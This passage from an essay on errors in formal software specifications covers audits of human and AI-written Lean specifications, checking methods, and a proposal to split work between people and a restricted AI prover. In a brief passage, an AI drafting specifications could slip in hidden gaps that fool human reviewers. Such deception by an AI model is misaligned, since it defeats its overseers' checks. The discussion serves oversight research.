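The IronFleet error was partly a disagreement about what the specification was meant to guarantee. Clients resend a request if they get no answer, so a server may receive it twice. IronFleet's servers recognised duplicates, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap. They had set out to prove a property called linearizability, which they understood not to include carrying out each request exactly once. Fonseca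 and colleagues thought most users would expect linearizability to include this.

The other specification error was in an example program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and anyone who can see the message should also be able to see the photo. After finding the message, the program checked for the message again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

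Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. One mistake in unverified code is enough to violate its intended properties, but a proved component can violate them only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains another that lets it through.

The study covered only three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed. But an earlier study of compilers, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, had a similar result. It found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, the verified one.

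Bounded model checking examines every run of a program up to a fixed length. To use it, an engineer writes a harness, a short program that calls the code with arbitrary inputs and states what must be true. A later study, *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026), reports specification errors in 35 harnesses from ten open-source projects.

Writing a specification can also expose mistakes in existing informal descriptions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a project that found incorrect function documentation and missing safety annotations in the library, but no new memory-safety vulnerabilities.

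### An audit of 161 specifications

The clearest evidence of how often people make mistakes in specifications comes from an AI benchmark, *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which contains human-written Lean specifications for 161 short programming problems. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and another 15 minutes for a fellow writer to review, or about 107 hours in total.

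Sosso and colleagues gave the problems to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The audit found that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80, the writer made a mistake in Lean. The most common was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q", which occurred in 15 problems. Suppose a function should return a list of n items whenever n is positive. If the specification requires that n is positive *and* the list has n items, no program can satisfy it when n is 0. In another 12 problems, missing brackets changed the meaning. Lean's arithmetic also led to mistakes, because subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when the numbers are natural numbers.

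Another 21 specifications misread the problem, so better knowledge of Lean would not have helped.

The audit suggests how many errors remain when people write a specification, review it once and stop. Under the proposed division of labour, a prover would receive specifications in this state. The error rate of one half probably doesn't apply to a system like seL4, because its abstract specification went through about 300 changes during years of proof, whereas Thakur and colleagues wrote correctness proofs for only a small random sample of their problems.

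### Ways to check a specification

The most direct check is to run the specification on examples. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes the item at a given position from a list. Counting from 0, removing position 2 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. A good specification accepts this answer and rejects three others:

- 1, 2, 4, which is too short
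- 2, 2, 4, 5, which changes an item before the gap
- 1, 2, 4, 4, which changes an item after it

Testing a specification on examples catches only the errors that those examples trigger. For example, the list 1, 2, 3 would not expose a specification that confuses the median with the midrange, because both are 2. Some specifications can't be run on examples at all. Thakur and colleagues wrote theirs in a form that a computer can't evaluate, so that models couldn't copy them as code.

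Checking a specification thoroughly can take more text than the specification itself. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar about writing better specifications, held at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Pamela Zave presented a formal model of network architecture there in which 62% of the code served only to check that the model was right.

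People can also check a specification by proving consequences they expect it to have. IronFleet's specification should have implied that one request to add 1 to a counter raises it by exactly 1. Fonseca and colleagues combined the specifications of the server and the counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. This method depends on somebody thinking of the right consequence. It also fails if the specification contradicts itself, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including the expected ones. Finding one program that meets the specification rules out such a contradiction.

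A third method tests whether the specification rejects deliberately broken programs. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of IronFleet's code and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the missing piece did. The tool rediscovered that the specification didn't require duplicates to be handled, after an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts depending on the function. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a similar tool for Dafny, tested on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

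A rejection can be misleading, however. IronFleet describes the protocol in one layer and implements it in another, so changing only one layer makes verification fail even if the specification would have allowed the new behaviour. The method also can't detect when a specification has the wrong aim. If the specification and the code both use the midrange when a different statistic was intended, the specification will still reject every program that computes something else, so the method will find no fault.

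Independent review can catch a specification with the wrong aim, but the audit of the 161 specifications showed that reviewers miss a lot. This may be partly because formulas are hard to read. At Dagstuhl, Shahar Maoz presented an experiment in which 181 participants answered questions about logical formulas. Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most.

A more demanding way to review a specification is to write a second one from the same description and try to prove the two equivalent. Sosso and colleagues' agents did this, and also tried to write programs and prove them correct against the human specifications. An earlier study they cite had tested the same specifications automatically, so the methods can be roughly compared. In all, 81 problems were flawed, counting one whose specification was correct but relied on a faulty definition.

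| Method | Flawed problems found |
|---|---|
| Automatic testing of the specifications | At most 18 |
| Trying to prove a program correct, Kimi K2.5 | 39 |
| Trying to prove a program correct, GPT-5.4 | 41 |
| Comparison with a second specification, Kimi K2.5 | 55 |
| Comparison with a second specification, GPT-5.4 | 72 |

Proof attempts revealed only about half of the flaws, because the agents could often write a program that met a wrong specification, especially one that was too weak. Claude proved programs correct for 13 of the 17 specifications that were apparently too weak, compared with 21 of the other 64 flawed problems.

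Comparing two specifications can miss a mistake that both contain. It can also pass specifications that no program can satisfy, because two such specifications count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found two cases of this.

Most of these checks also look at one run at a time, so they would miss a leaked secret.

### Specifications written by AI

Researchers score a specification on whether it is sound and complete. It is sound if every program that satisfies it is correct, and complete if every correct program satisfies it. The one-line sorting specification, for example, is complete but not sound.

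In 2025, the best model on the VERINA benchmark, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt. VERINA tries to check each specification by proof and otherwise relies on tests. The CLEVER benchmark is stricter and requires the model to prove its specification equivalent to a human one that it didn't see while writing. In the original experiments, no model did this for more than 3 of the 161 problems.

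A year later the results were very different. Sosso and colleagues gave each model some general advice on writing specifications, along with examples of correct behaviour:

| Model | Specifications judged valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent to the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 140 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 123 | 42 |

A specification is valid if it matches a reasonable reading of the description. Most of the gap between the two columns comes from errors in the human specifications, since a correct specification can't be equivalent to a wrong one.

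By this count, Claude's specifications were much better than those of the benchmark's human writers. The comparison is not quite fair, because each model judged its own specifications. Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's work by hand and found its judgements reliable, but the count of 80 flawed human specifications is more certain because the people who wrote them agreed they were flawed. The tasks were also short puzzles, each describing a single function.

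Specifications written by AI seem to go wrong in a different way from those written by people. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude's errors were mostly missing requirements, and few were mistakes in using Lean. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a much smaller model that wrote programs and specifications in Dafny. Of its 115 failures, 51 did not verify. In another 60, the specification was weaker than the reference, and the program often passed verification.

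When a specification fails to verify, somebody notices. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) grades errors by severity, from faulty syntax to faulty logic, and all the grades are for errors that make the verifier fail. The 60 weak specifications in *Re:Form* would be more dangerous in practice, because many would have looked like successes without a reference to compare them with.

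Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan review the field in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* and find that models write single assertions more reliably than full contracts. One system wrote correct assertions about hardware 89% of the time, while another produced successful specifications for 279 of 384 programs, or 73%. In Beg and colleagues' own experiments, an expert checked every specification.

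AI does fairly well at turning engineers' existing written requirements into formal properties. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 79% of the properties an AI system produced were logically equivalent to the ones people had written by hand. The comparison also exposed a human error in an earlier study.

AI-written specifications are already useful for finding bugs. The agents in *Specula* wrote models of 48 systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68.

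The drone project that Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented at Dagstuhl was much more open-ended. People and AI agents both started with a broad goal, search-and-rescue drones that can adapt to different missions, and had to turn it into increasingly formal designs. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they settled on details too early, lost track of context and let the meaning of terms drift. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions" because they look like specifications but can't be used as specifications. People kept rewording the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalised it.

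Participants at Dagstuhl saw a role for AI in generating and explaining specifications, but one working group strongly rejected using language models for verification itself. Another group thought non-experts shouldn't use AI to help them describe a field, because they can't judge the AI's answers. This second group recommended that experts use AI to draft descriptions and suggest unusual cases.

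Sosso and colleagues' results weaken the case against using AI to judge specifications, at least small ones. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 flawed problems and only 8 of the 80 sound ones. In five of those eight, the description was in fact ambiguous.

A related worry raised at Dagstuhl still applies. A model that writes both the specification and the code may misread the description the same way both times, which would remove the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues thought had protected the verified protocols.

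### Guessing what people want

These results create a dilemma for the proposed division of labour. To help write a specification, an AI has to infer what people intend, which means modelling them at least to some extent. Without that help, people have to write the specification themselves, and this becomes the slowest part of the work once machines do the proving.

How much an AI needs to know about people to write a specification depends on the description it is given. "In ascending order" has a fixed meaning, so the AI can translate it without knowing anything about who wrote it. But one of the CLEVER problems asks for a function that recognises dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy, and the description doesn't make clear whether the month and day need two digits, which would rule out 3-7-2026. To choose, an AI has to know how people usually write dates, or what this person wants them for.

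Thirteen of the 161 descriptions had at least two defensible readings, and no AI specification for those thirteen matched the human one. Sosso and colleagues tried to solve this by asking Claude to list every reasonable reading of the problems it hadn't yet matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 problems, but only 15 of them, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the human version. Flawed human specifications explain many of the failures, but even among the 80 sound problems, listing readings raised the number matched only from 61 to 65.

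This is arguably a very shallow kind of mind-reading. The restriction described on Arbital allows a short list of simple, approved models of people, and a table of common date formats would surely qualify. That might be enough for problems like these, but not for a new product, where much of what the specification needs has never been written down and the drone agents' difficulties are likely to return. There is also no evidence that a restricted AI could do as well even on the small problems, since all the models in these experiments learned from general human text.

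Another option is to have an ordinary AI that understands people draft the specification, and a mind-restricted AI prove that the code meets it. This would save people a lot of writing. However, the system that knows how to persuade people would be writing the one text that no checker can judge. A specification with a hidden gap looks much like a good one. Half of the CLEVER specifications were arguably wrong even after human review, though nobody had been trying to hide anything. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about plans that merely look good to an auditor applies fully to a specification drafted this way.

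People could reduce this risk by asking several unrelated models for specifications and comparing them with a prover, which can show exactly where two drafts differ. People then only have to settle those cases. This protects against one model's mistakes or tricks, but not against a misreading that all the models share because their training was similar.

### Looking for flaws without knowing the aim

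One compromise is for people to write the specification and a restricted AI to check it only for contradictions and unintended consequences. The AI reports facts about the specification, with proofs where possible, and people decide whether those facts are a problem, so the AI doesn't have to decide what anybody wants.

The best test of this idea so far comes from *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 43 software projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications. While preparing it, the researchers let AI agents submit formal proofs that the reference code violated a specification, that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradicted each other.

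The agents found 38 defective specifications in nine of the projects. One pair concerned Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required a function to recognise the equals sign. The other required the same function to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the computer's numbering of characters, including the equals sign, so no program could satisfy both. Manual review had missed the contradiction, although the proof of it was one line long.

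Another group of specifications, for operations on two rows of bits, required the result to be as long as the first row, but the code stops at the end of the shorter row. Any pair with a shorter second row was therefore a counterexample, and Ye and colleagues repaired the specifications by requiring the two rows to have equal lengths. Of the 38 defects, 17 were missing conditions of this kind and 18 were mistakes in translation.

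A person had to examine every finding because a valid proof of a contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong. Using a second AI auditor also helped. Claude found 33 of the defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, and both found 25 of them. Codex also rejected a human repair that would have introduced a new error.

Vero also shows how a restricted AI could reveal that a property is too weak. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, using a well-known fast algorithm. When the agents were free to write their own code, three of the four instead wrote programs that try every possible assignment. Such a program is easy to prove correct, but for 20 workers it has to check about 2.4 billion billion assignments. The specification allowed this because it had no requirement about speed. An AI could find such a program by looking for the easiest one to prove correct, and anyone who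 ran it would notice that the specification needs a speed requirement.

When a description is ambiguous, the AI could look for two programs that both satisfy the specification but give different answers to the same input. It could then show a person, for example, that one program accepts 3-7-2026 and the other rejects it, and ask which is right, so that it doesn't have to guess what the person intended.

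Many specifications leave choices open on purpose. The abstract specification of seL4, for example, lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, and people would soon tire of confirming that they don't mind which one it picks. An AI that understood its users could first show them the surprising differences between allowed behaviours, while a restricted one could sort the differences only by something mechanical, such as the length of the input.

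The CLEVER errors give a rough idea of how much this approach could find. Most of the 48 slips in Lean probably made a specification too easy to satisfy, or impossible to satisfy for some inputs, and an AI could discover this without reading the description. It could not recognise the 21 misreadings without the description, because a precise specification of the midrange, for example, has no fault in itself. The most effective method in the audit was to write a second specification from the description and compare it with the first, which requires some inference about what people meant.

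Ye and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their audit can show that a specification is impossible to satisfy, but not that it is complete or expresses the right meaning. Their auditors were also ordinary language models. The proofs these models submitted contain no facts about people, but it is unclear whether a restricted AI would be as good at finding such proofs.

False assumptions about the environment aren't visible in the specification, so finding them takes a different kind of search, but it doesn't require much knowledge of people either. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools, which duplicate messages, interrupt disk operations and alter code, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. A restricted AI that knows about networks and disks could write many more such tests.

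People also have to understand what the AI finds. At Dagstuhl, Alcino Cunha described a large study of students learning Alloy, a specification language whose tools draw a picture of each counterexample. The study compared several kinds of hints, including counterexamples. None improved what the students remembered later, and only hints that showed exactly where the error was helped them correct it at the time. Professional engineers may do better, but a counterexample that is easy to check can still be hard to learn from. A restricted AI could point to the faulty line in a contradiction like the one about the equals sign. It could not do this for a misreading, because the lines of the specification would all be consistent with each other.
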